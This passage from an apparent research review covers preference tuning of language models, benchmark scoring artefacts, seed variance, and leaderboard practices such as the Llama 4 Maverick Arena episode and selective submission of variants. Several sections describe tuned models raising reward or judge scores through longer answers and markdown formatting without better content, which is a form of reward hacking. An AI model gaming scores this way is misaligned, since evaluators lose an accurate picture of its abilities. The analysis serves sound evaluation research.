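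Outside safety training, filtering may hurt performance too much to be worthwhile. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) applied the CHES filter to UltraFeedback and measured how often the tuned model's replies won, corrected for length. The win rate was 8.13% when the filter kept 90% of the pairs and 6.16% when it kept half. Adding an SFT term gave 4.25%. The paper argues for a training method that can learn from difficult pairs instead of discarding them. It didn't measure refusals, so it doesn't contradict the safety result, but a developer who wants one dataset for both safety and general reply quality has to balance the two.

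Researchers still disagree about the cause of displacement. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes it partly to interference between pairs. Training a model on one pair made the chosen answer more likely, but in a larger dataset, updates from other pairs sometimes made it less likely. Razin and colleagues showed that training on one pair can be enough to cause displacement, and under their theory, other pairs could make it worse.

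Other proposed remedies change the training method. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes how the loss penalises drift from the reference model, while *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes a different way to train on ambiguous pairs. Yuan added an SFT term in the experiment on company filings, which largely stopped the chosen answers from becoming less likely, but the model still became much worse at sorting questions. Preventing displacement therefore doesn't prevent every kind of damage.

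### PPO and larger models

PPO trains on the model's own answers, so mismatched pairs should harm it less. In the SafeRLHF experiments, it did almost as well on Llama 1 7B as on Llama 2 7B, with a safety rate of 98.6%. PPO still depends on a reward model trained on the same pairs.

Surface cues may also be a smaller problem for PPO. Any model trained with DPO can act as a reward model, with the change in an answer's log-probability as its score. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO-trained models used this way with the separate reward models that PPO uses. Both kinds were trained to prefer answers that agreed with a statement, then tested on reworded answers. The separate reward models ranked every reworded pair correctly. The DPO-trained models were right only about 2% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing,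 because they had learned particular words instead of their meaning.

That test used models of about 1 billion parameters and only a few fixed answers. With UltraFeedback and models of up to 8 billion parameters, separate reward models again did better on paraphrases and translations, but they had no clear advantage on mathematics and code. Wang and colleagues tested only DPO, so it is unknown how much PPO would reduce the attack success rates in their experiment.

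Training on a model's own current answers doesn't fully prevent displacement. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder form in GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several attempts at the same problem. After one update, the probability of some correct solutions fell or barely rose, especially when the incorrect attempts were nearly right. Removing the penalty for incorrect attempts made correct ones much more likely but lowered average test performance by 1.3%. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports that the effect grew until training collapsed in a 3-billion-parameter model trained to use a search tool.

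Those experiments involved mathematics and search, where displacement doesn't produce harmful answers. In safety training, PPO could correct the problem, because the reward model can give low scores to any harmful answers the model starts to write. This works only if the reward model can distinguish harmful answers from safe ones, and the 13B reward model that Ivison and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback did little better than chance on safety questions.

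None of the three explanations has been tested on safety in a model much larger than 8 billion parameters. The displacement experiment showed no obvious benefit from size, since refusals fell by 41 points in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and by 26 points in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. A larger model that already refuses nearly every unsafe request would produce even more pairs with two refusals, so training it on unfiltered pairs of its own answers could carry the same risk.

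## Format, length and chance in the scores

A benchmark score can change after tuning even if the model's ability stays the same. The model may have learned to put its answers where a marking script looks for them, or to write the longer answers that a judge model prefers. The change may also be due to chance in the training run. Any of these can move a score by several points, which is as large as many of the differences between datasets and algorithms in the earlier sections.

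### Answer format

A script that scores GSM8K has to find the final answer in the model's reply. A strict script accepts a number only in a set format, while a flexible one usually takes the last number in the reply. Li scored the tuned Qwen 2.5 models both ways.

| Model | 3B, strict | 3B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
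| DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

DPO raised the 3-billion-parameter model's mathematics score by 5.8 points under strict marking but lowered it by 20 points under flexible marking. The strict score rose because the model put more of its correct answers in the required format, about 38% after DPO compared with about 17% before. If that share had stayed at 17%, the strict score would have fallen from 10.7 to about 7.3.

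Flexible marking also makes mistakes, because it takes the last number in a reply as the answer, and a model that gives the right answer may go on to write a different number. That could explain why SimPO's flexible score at 7 billion parameters is lower than its strict score. Li attributes much of SimPO's first place at that size to well-formatted answers, and SimPO ranks fourth of the five methods tested under flexible marking.

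The problem also affects multiple-choice tests. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) studied models trained not by preference tuning but by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The base model said the correct answer to one question about speed was "B) 5 m/s", while the trained model put the letter B in a box, as is common in mathematics. A script that looked only for boxes marked the first reply wrong and the second right.

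On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, two such scripts measured a gain of 30.6 points from training. Lyu's script, which accepted a clearly stated answer in either form, measured 9.8 points, and a third public script, which also looked for letters in the text, measured 1.0. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public scripts and 4.0 with Lyu's, so 82% of the gain measured with the public scripts came from format. The estimate was 77% when language models were used to read a sample of the replies.

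The share was only about 2% for a 32-billion-parameter pair, whose base model already boxed nearly all its answers when asked. Lyu also chose the prompts and applied some of the scripts to tests they weren't written for, so the 82% is not an estimate for published scores.

Format can also produce an apparent loss. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used SFT to teach several models to reason in Greek. All 12 tuned versions they compared seemed to do worse on common-sense questions, by about 3 points. When the researchers asked the same questions in a more constrained answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points.

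Scoring a model by the probabilities of the answer options, as in the original MMLU procedure, avoids this problem because the model doesn't write a reply. For other tests, a developer can score the stored replies again with a second script, without retraining the model.

### Longer answers in preference data

People often have good reason to choose the longer of two answers, since it may contain more information. But training can turn a slight preference for length into a strong one. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) showed this with PPO on Llama 7B and three preference datasets. People labelled the answers in WebGPT, and the labels in Stack came from votes on a question-and-answer site. In RLCD, a language model generated both the better and worse answers.

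| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was chosen | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average answer length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer length after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of PPO against SFT | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate of PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

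To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each band. On WebGPT, answers of the same length received almost the same reward after PPO as before, so nearly all the improvement came from longer answers.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored the content:

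$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length of } y}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when the answer has the target length $L$, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. In comparisons by judges built on OpenAI models, models trained with this formula beat the SFT model about as often as models trained with a real reward model did.

The judges' preference for length can't fully explain those wins. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight SFT answers, the win rate was only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these answers were longer than those from length-only training. They suggest that the penalty for drifting from the reference model discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

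Reward models seem to learn about length because it is easy to learn. In these experiments, their predictions stayed uncertain for most training pairs and became confident for a few, usually those where the longer answer was chosen. Balancing the data by length worked well on Stack, where the tuned model wrote shorter answers and beat ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the reward still rose strongly with length after balancing.

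More recent corrections have had limited success. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) added training pairs that penalised several superficial traits, which reduced the average mismatch between reward models and people by 6.9%.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted reward for every token. The answers got shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its MMLU score didn't change, so that test would not have revealed either problem. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. The paper also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out such a side effect.

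### Length and style in model judges

If a judge model shares the biases of the preference data, tuning can raise the win rate without improving the content. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on pairs of answers that should have tied. The formatted answers used markdown, such as headings, bullet points and bold text. The bias scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other, so zero means no preference.

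| Judge | Preference for longer answers | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Judges disagreed about length, but all five preferred markdown, four of them strongly. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A model that learns to use more headings and bullet points could therefore raise its scores more with these judges than with people.

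A link between length and a judge's score isn't always a bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the link effectively disappeared after controlling for human scores, because people also rated the longer answers more highly. People may share the judges' bias, though, in which case controlling for their scores would hide it.

### Correcting win rates for length

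*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the correction that AlpacaEval 2 uses. It fits a statistical model to the judge's choices and then estimates how often the tested model would win if its answers were as long as its rival's. As *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the model has three parts. In simplified form,

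$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(a + \phi \tanh(d) + g_x\big)$$

Here $a$ is the difference in ability between the two models, $d$ is the difference in length between their answers, $\phi$ is the strength of the judge's preference for length, and $g_x$ adjusts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. The tanh function levels off, so each extra paragraph matters less than the one before. The correction sets $d$ to zero and averages the resulting probabilities over all instructions.

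Suppose the tested model is slightly weaker than its rival ($a$ = −0.2) but writes longer answers ($d$ = 1). If $\phi$ is 1 and $g_x$ is 0, the model wins with probability σ(−0.2 + 0.76), or 64%. Removing the length difference lowers the probability to σ(−0.2), or 45%, which puts the model behind its rival.

*RainbowPO* (2024) reports that the length correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. That result covers a leaderboard of different models, which are easier to rank than two versions of one model. It also depends on the votes of Arena users, who may themselves prefer longer answers.

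Two reasonable ways of correcting for length can produce different winners. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared a regression like the one above with a simpler method, which keeps only the prompts where the two answers differ in length by at most 25%. With a Claude Haiku model as judge, Google's Flash-Lite model ranked above Flash under the simpler method but below it under the regression. Neither method corrects for markdown, which biased four of Soumik's five judges more than length did.

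### Random seeds

Training twice on the same data with the same settings usually gives two different models, because the random seed changes the order of the examples. Li's first experiments seemed to show no such variation, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with DPO scored exactly 51.18% on GSM8K with each of three seeds.

The cause was a bug in Li's program, which never passed the chosen seed to the component that shuffles the training examples. That component defaults to seed 0, so all three runs used the same examples in the same order and produced the same model. After fixing the bug, Li reran the training for each method.

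| Method | Before the fix | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 53.9 | 55.2 | 54.0 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.2 | 52.0 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.3 | 53.2 | 48.9 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.6 | 49.4 | 48.2 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 41.1 |

The order of the averages stayed the same, but KTO's worst run scored below DPO's best, so a researcher with one run of each could have ranked DPO above KTO. DPO's original score was higher than all three of its new ones. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%, a difference slightly larger than DPO's average gain over the starting model.

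The fault may also have affected Li's larger comparison of DPO variants. For 12 of the 20 methods, the final training loss was the same for all five seeds, which suggests that the seed still wasn't changing the training. The spread Li reports for those methods is therefore hard to interpret.

In other preference-tuning experiments, scores varied between runs by anything from almost nothing to several points. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO scores had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.5 points across three seeds. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, reports two KTO runs on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall, and 35.0% and 41.5% on questions involving four events. Two SimPO runs both scored 57.2% overall but differed by 2 points on the four-event questions, which shows that an average can hide chance variation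 as well as real changes. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, DPO generally made the models' political opinions less sensitive to the seed.

Safety scores can vary even more. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary instructions with five different seeds. After four passes through the data, the share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds, a difference of about 40 of the 440 requests. Part of this spread came from randomness in how the models wrote their replies. Every fine-tuned version was still clearly less safe than the original model, so chance affected only the size of the drop in safety. The study used supervised fine-tuning, so the spread after preference tuning with DPO or PPO could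 be different.

Chance can also affect scores by changing how often a model follows the required format. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model three times, again with SFT, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. In the low-scoring run, 41% of replies lacked the answer line specified in the prompt, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. The 7.7-point range was larger than any difference they had measured between single runs with different data or training recipes.

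Judges are another source of chance. *Pinned and Still Unstable* describes a comparison of two Llama models in which a Gemini judge reversed the result in four of ten repeats.

### How large a difference has to be

Suppose scores from repeated training runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, close to the 2.27 that Li reports for DPO with five seeds. About 95% of runs then score within 4 points of the average. Now suppose a researcher tunes one copy of a model on dataset A and another on dataset B. Both scores vary, so the standard deviation of their difference is 2 × √2, or 2.8 points. If the datasets were equally good, the scores would still differ by more than 5.5 points (1.96 × 2.8) in 5% of such comparisons.

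More runs reduce the threshold. With $n$ runs per dataset and a standard deviation of $s$, it is

$$1.96 \times s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

The table uses $s = 2$. Its last column gives the true difference that an experiment would detect 90% of the time.

| Runs per dataset | Difference needed at the 5% threshold | True difference detected 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
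| 5 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

By this standard, the 14.6-point range in truthfulness across the 14 datasets tested on Tülu 2 is far too large to be due to chance. The 1.7-point advantage of fine-grained UltraFeedback labels on the same measure could easily be due to chance if it came from one run with each type of label. The actual chance variation in those scores may be smaller or larger than 2 points.

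Confirming small effects takes many runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's runs had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and they calculated that detecting a 6.3-point difference 90% of the time would take about 11 runs of each version. A 3.2-point difference would take about 40. These numbers are rough because the standard deviation was estimated from only three runs, and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

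Testing many methods makes a false positive more likely. Suppose a researcher compares 20 variants with plain DPO, and none is really better or worse. Each still has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold. If the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would cross it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With one run per variant, the best of the 20 would typically score about 3.7 points above their shared true average, and someone who saw only that score could mistake it for a real improvement.

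The Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold for each of these 20 comparisons to 0.25%. With five runs per variant, the difference needed for significance rises from 2.5 to 3.8 points. This makes false winners less likely but real ones easier to miss. A variant that was truly 3 points better than DPO would reach the 3.8-point threshold only about a quarter of the time.

In Li's experiment, DPOP scored higher than DPO and AlphaPO scored lower, and both differences were significant at the ordinary 5% threshold. With ORPO and SimPO, that makes four of 19 variants that differed from DPO. Chance alone would produce about one, so ORPO or DPOP may really be better. Retraining only those two and plain DPO with new seeds would be a fairer test, because two comparisons need a much milder correction for multiple testing than 19.

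## Why scores from different developers are hard to compare

The experiments described so far changed one ingredient and kept the others as similar as possible. Finished models from two developers usually differ in their base model, SFT, preference data and tuning method, and sometimes in how they were tested. If one model scores 5 points higher than the other, all these differences and chance may have contributed to the gap. Readers can't tell how much each contributed from the two published scores alone.

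### Splitting a difference into parts

Ivison and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that allow such a split. They trained Llama 3 8B on the same SFT data as Tülu 2 13B, which is based on the older Llama 2. The table shows each model's average score across six groups of tests, before and after PPO with UltraFeedback and the 70B reward model.

| Training | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
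| SFT | 56.8 | 61.3 |
| SFT, then PPO | 62.8 | 65.8 |

Moving from the lowest score to the highest adds 9.0 points. Changing only the base model adds 4.5, and changing only the tuning adds 6.0. Those two effects come to 10.5, so the full breakdown needs a third term:

$$\underbrace{65.8-56.8}_{9.0} \;=\; \underbrace{61.3-56.8}_{\text{base model: } 4.5} \;+\; \underbrace{62.8-56.8}_{\text{tuning: } 6.0} \;+\; \underbrace{(-1.5)}_{\text{interaction}}$$

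The interaction is negative because PPO helped the newer model less than the older one. The base model's contribution therefore depends on the order of the changes. It is 4.5 points if the base model changes first and 3.0 if the tuning changes first. The interaction is also negative, at −1.4, when DPO replaces PPO. This makes chance a less likely explanation, although the two calculations share two of their four scores.

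Llama 3 8B scores 3.0 to 4.5 points higher than Llama 2 13B when both have had the same training. But if one group had published only a score of 62.8 for Llama 2 13B after PPO, and another only a score of 61.3 for Llama 3 8B after SFT, a reader might conclude that Llama 2 13B is the better base model.

Four scores were enough here because only two ingredients changed. If the base model, SFT data, preference data, tuning method and test set-up each had just two options, there would be 32 combinations, and a complete breakdown would need a score for each. Six scores would be enough if the ingredients didn't interact, but they do. UltraFeedback, for example, raised Qwen's IFEval score by 7.7 points but lowered Llama's by 0.9. Measuring how much scores vary by chance would also require repeated runs with different random seeds.

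The individual tests show a clearer division of labour than the average does.

| Tests | Newer base model, same SFT | PPO on the older model | PPO on the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | +2.6 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Reasoning | +10.8 | +6.1 | +2.2 |
| Coding | +11.3 | +2.2 | −1.4 |
| Truthfulness | +2.6 | +15.7 | +13.6 |
| Safety | +1.0 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Instruction following | −1.6 | +11.6 | +13.2 |

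A lead in coding can come from the base model or from the preference data. The newer base model mainly improved reasoning and coding, while PPO mainly improved truthfulness and instruction following. But preference data about code raised HumanEval scores by more than 10 points on several models, with no change of base model.

### Eight assistants from one base model

Ivison and colleagues also tested assistants that other groups had built on Llama 2 13B: Meta's Llama 2 Chat, Nous Research's Nous Hermes, and Vicuna, from the research group LMSYS. The last five rows show versions of Tülu 2. For the final row, the PPO prompts included extra mathematics and coding questions.

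| Model | Safety | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Knowledge | Instruction following | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, untuned | 32.7 | 37.0 | 32.7 | 52.0 | – | 30.7 | – |
| Llama 2 Chat | 91.9 | 24.7 | 88.0 | 53.2 | 51.2 | 36.9 | 57.7 |
| Nous Hermes | 43.9 | 43.5 | 80.5 | 53.2 | 38.7 | 47.7 | 51.3 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 92.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 54.5 | 45.8 | 38.5 | 55.6 |
| Tülu 2, SFT only | 91.8 | 47.8 | 56.6 | 55.4 | 44.2 | 45.1 | 56.8 |
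| Tülu 2, DPO | 91.9 | 50.9 | 69.3 | 55.3 | 52.8 | 45.9 | 61.0 |
| Tülu 2, PPO, 13B reward model | 91.8 | 52.0 | 71.5 | 56.0 | 54.4 | 47.7 | 62.2 |
| Tülu 2, PPO, 70B reward model | 91.9 | 53.9 | 72.3 | 55.4 | 55.8 | 47.3 | 62.8 |
| Tülu 2, PPO, mixed prompts | 92.7 | 53.1 | 71.0 | 55.3 | 54.0 | 48.4 | 62.4 |

All eight assistants share a base model, yet their average scores span 11.5 points, more than twice the 4.5 points that Tülu's SFT model gained from the newer base model. Reasoning scores range from 24.7 to 53.9, while knowledge scores differ by less than 3 points. Safety scores range from 43.9 to 92.7, but only because of Nous Hermes, since the other seven assistants score within a point of one another.

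Models with the same base model and training algorithm can still score differently. Meta trained Llama 2 Chat with SFT and PPO, the same methods used for the best PPO version of Tülu 2, but Llama 2 Chat scores 29.2 points lower on reasoning and 15.7 points higher on truthfulness. Its reasoning score is also 12.3 points below the untuned base model's. Tuning may have made it worse at reasoning, or the scoring script may handle the format of its answers badly.

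Preference tuning can't account for the whole spread, because the groups also used different SFT data. Tülu 2 already scored higher on reasoning after SFT than the three assistants from other groups. Among the five versions of Tülu 2, which share the same SFT, reasoning scores vary by 6.1 points and safety scores by 0.9. The choice of tests may also favour Tülu 2, since Ivison and colleagues extended the set that the Tülu project already used.

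### Changes in the test

Test set-ups can affect two models differently even when both come from the same developer. In April 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis began accepting replies such as "The best answer is A" when it extracted answers to multiple-choice questions. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 Scout on the firm's combined index from 36 to 43, while the larger Llama 4 Maverick rose only from 49 to 50. The scoring change alone narrowed the gap between the two models from 13 points to 7.

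If one developer had marked Scout with the old rule and another had marked a competing model with the new one, a reader would have had no reason to suspect that 7 points of the difference came from the marking. Running both models through the same script avoids this problem, but it doesn't help if a developer submits a different version of the model from the one it releases.

### Llama 4 Maverick

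When Meta launched Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the model, but the version it made available to download was different.

The experimental version ranked second, but fell to fifth under style control, which corrects for features such as length and formatting. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, then added the downloadable version. It ranked 32nd on April 12.

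LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. According to The Decoder, the model's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It added that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy did not match what LMArena expected of developers, and that LMArena was updating the policy.

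Meta told The Verge, a technology news site, that the Llama 4 model used for the benchmark was a version optimised for chat and that it experimented with many variants. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". But Meta hadn't explained that the score didn't apply to the downloadable model. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets. He attributed reports of uneven quality to services that hadn't yet set the model up correctly.

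Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. This is especially misleading in a table of scores, because readers assume that all the scores come from one model.

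The case illustrates how much tuning can affect a rank, but it doesn't cleanly measure the effect, because none of these accounts describes how the two versions' training differed. A drop of 30 places can also make the difference between the versions look larger than it is, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly equal scores.

### Choosing the best of many variants

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million Arena comparisons involving 243 models and found that some developers had privately tested many variants before choosing one to release. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and Google had 10 during the months studied. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

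As in the earlier example of 20 equally good DPO variants, the best of several scores is usually too high. If vote-to-vote chance gives each score a standard deviation of $s$, the best of $N$ equal variants will on average exceed their true score by about

$$0.56\,s \;\;(N=2), \qquad 1.54\,s \;\;(N=10), \qquad 2.0\,s \;\;(N=27), \qquad 2.25\,s \;\;(N=50)$$

Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about plus or minus 21 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11. With that much error, a developer who submitted 27 identical copies could expect the highest-scoring one to be about 22 points too high.

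They also submitted two versions of Aya-Vision-32B that were strong on different benchmarks. These scored 1097 and 1059, and nine models ranked between them. With a 38-point lead, the higher-scoring version should win about 55% of comparisons with the other. The margins of error overlap here too, so part of the gap may be chance.

A simulation in the same paper suggests larger gains, but the paper gives inconsistent figures: about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. LMArena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This fits the formula above if the standard deviation is about 5 points, which it might be with more votes than the Aya models received.

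LMArena also argued that the inflation disappears as new votes come in after release. New votes do correct for luck, but a variant that visitors really prefer will keep its higher score. LMArena considers helping developers find their best model a proper job for a benchmark. However, the best model for Arena voters may not be the best for other uses, and a developer who chooses from 27 variants is more likely to find one that voters like than an equally capable developer who submits only one.

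Singh and colleagues disagree with LMArena about whether access to private testing was fair. They describe the testing as an unstated policy that benefited a few companies. LMArena replied that it had published the policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit variants if LMArena had capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

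LMArena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison found this reply disappointing because the unpublished scores would help outsiders judge how well a company builds models. They would also let readers estimate how much selection raised a winning score.

### Training on the leaderboard's own data

Developers whose models appear on the Arena can also collect its users' prompts, and some collect far more than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%. Old prompts are useful because users often repeat them. In January 2025, users repeated 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 word for word.

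To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model, using SFT rather than preference tuning. Each copy received the same number of updates, and only the share of training examples from Arena comparisons varied. The other examples came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers to the Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

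| Share of Arena data | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate rose by 26.4 points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 112%. Knowledge scores fell slightly. Two developers with the same base model and training budget could therefore publish very different Arena-Hard scores, even if neither cheated or found a better training method.

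LMArena objected that the experiment didn't directly test Chatbot Arena, because Arena-Hard has a fixed set of prompts and no human votes. Singh and colleagues had relied on a reported 98.6% correlation between the two rankings. That correlation describes a broad range of models, so it doesn't establish that a gain from this kind of training would carry over to human voters. The experiment is strong evidence about Arena-Hard, but weaker evidence about Chatbot Arena.

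People who ask questions like those on the Arena may well prefer the model trained on Arena data, so the extra points are not necessarily worthless. MMLU tests something different, so its flat score shows only that the improvement was not general.

Arena scores from different dates are also hard to compare because the mix of prompts has changed. The share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and math and coding questions became more common. A model that LMArena stopped testing keeps a score based on the older mix. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, though LMArena's code officially listed only 47 as retired. In their simulation with four models, removing one halfway through a change in the mix altered the final rank of all four.

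### Giving every model the same training first

One way to reduce these differences is to prepare every model for the test in the same way. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) does this by fine-tuning all the models on examples of the task before testing them. Training on the task is different from training on the test's own questions, which would let a model memorise the answers. The paper compares its approach to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage and the organisers responded by letting everyone do it.

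They studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around then, developers began to report adding instruction data to pretraining or choosing pretraining data by its effect on benchmarks. To compare the two groups at equal cost, the researchers fitted the formula

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

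$A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ is the computation used to pretrain it and $r$ is the score from guessing. Accuracy starts to rise above guessing when $\log C$ passes $c_e$, and $\alpha$ sets how fast it rises. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the average lead of newer models over older ones pretrained with the same amount of computation.

That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing it on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics examples before testing it on GSM8K. The lead shrank to 0.5 points on each test, too small to be statistically significant.

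The researchers tested this explanation by deliberately creating the same kind of lead. Older models fine-tuned on the task data scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without this fine-tuning. Training both groups further on the task reduced each lead to 0.6 points.

Changing the question format had a similar effect. MMLU lists four lettered options, while the usual versions of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a common-sense test, compare the probabilities the model assigns to each option's text as a continuation. The table shows the gap between newer and older models in each format.

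| Test | Text of each option | Lettered options | Lettered options, after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

The newer models' lead on MMLU therefore came mostly from being better at lettered multiple-choice questions, not from knowing more. Memorised test questions probably don't explain the lead, because it also appeared on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag once their questions used that format. Practice with the format thus raises scores even when answers are scored by the probabilities of the letters.

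The adjustment also changed comparisons between developers. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 had looked better than Llama 2 and Pythia at the same amount of pretraining, but after the adjustment all three families followed similar trends. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same general pattern in another 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

The GSM8K result can be interpreted differently, because 600,000 mathematics examples can teach a model mathematics, whereas practising multiple-choice questions may teach it little beyond the format. A newer model that learned mathematics during pretraining is better at it when released. Giving every model the same training removes that lead by teaching the others mathematics too, so the resulting scores measure how well a model can do after that training rather than what it could do before it.

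### How far equal training helps

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried the method on 24 benchmarks and 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training set, which produced 1,464 tuned models. For each one, they tried three learning rates and chose the best result on held-out questions.

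Kendall's tau measures how closely two benchmarks' rankings of models agree. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 without the extra training to 0.76 with it. If there are no ties, that means agreement on 88% of model pairs instead of 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and tau between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

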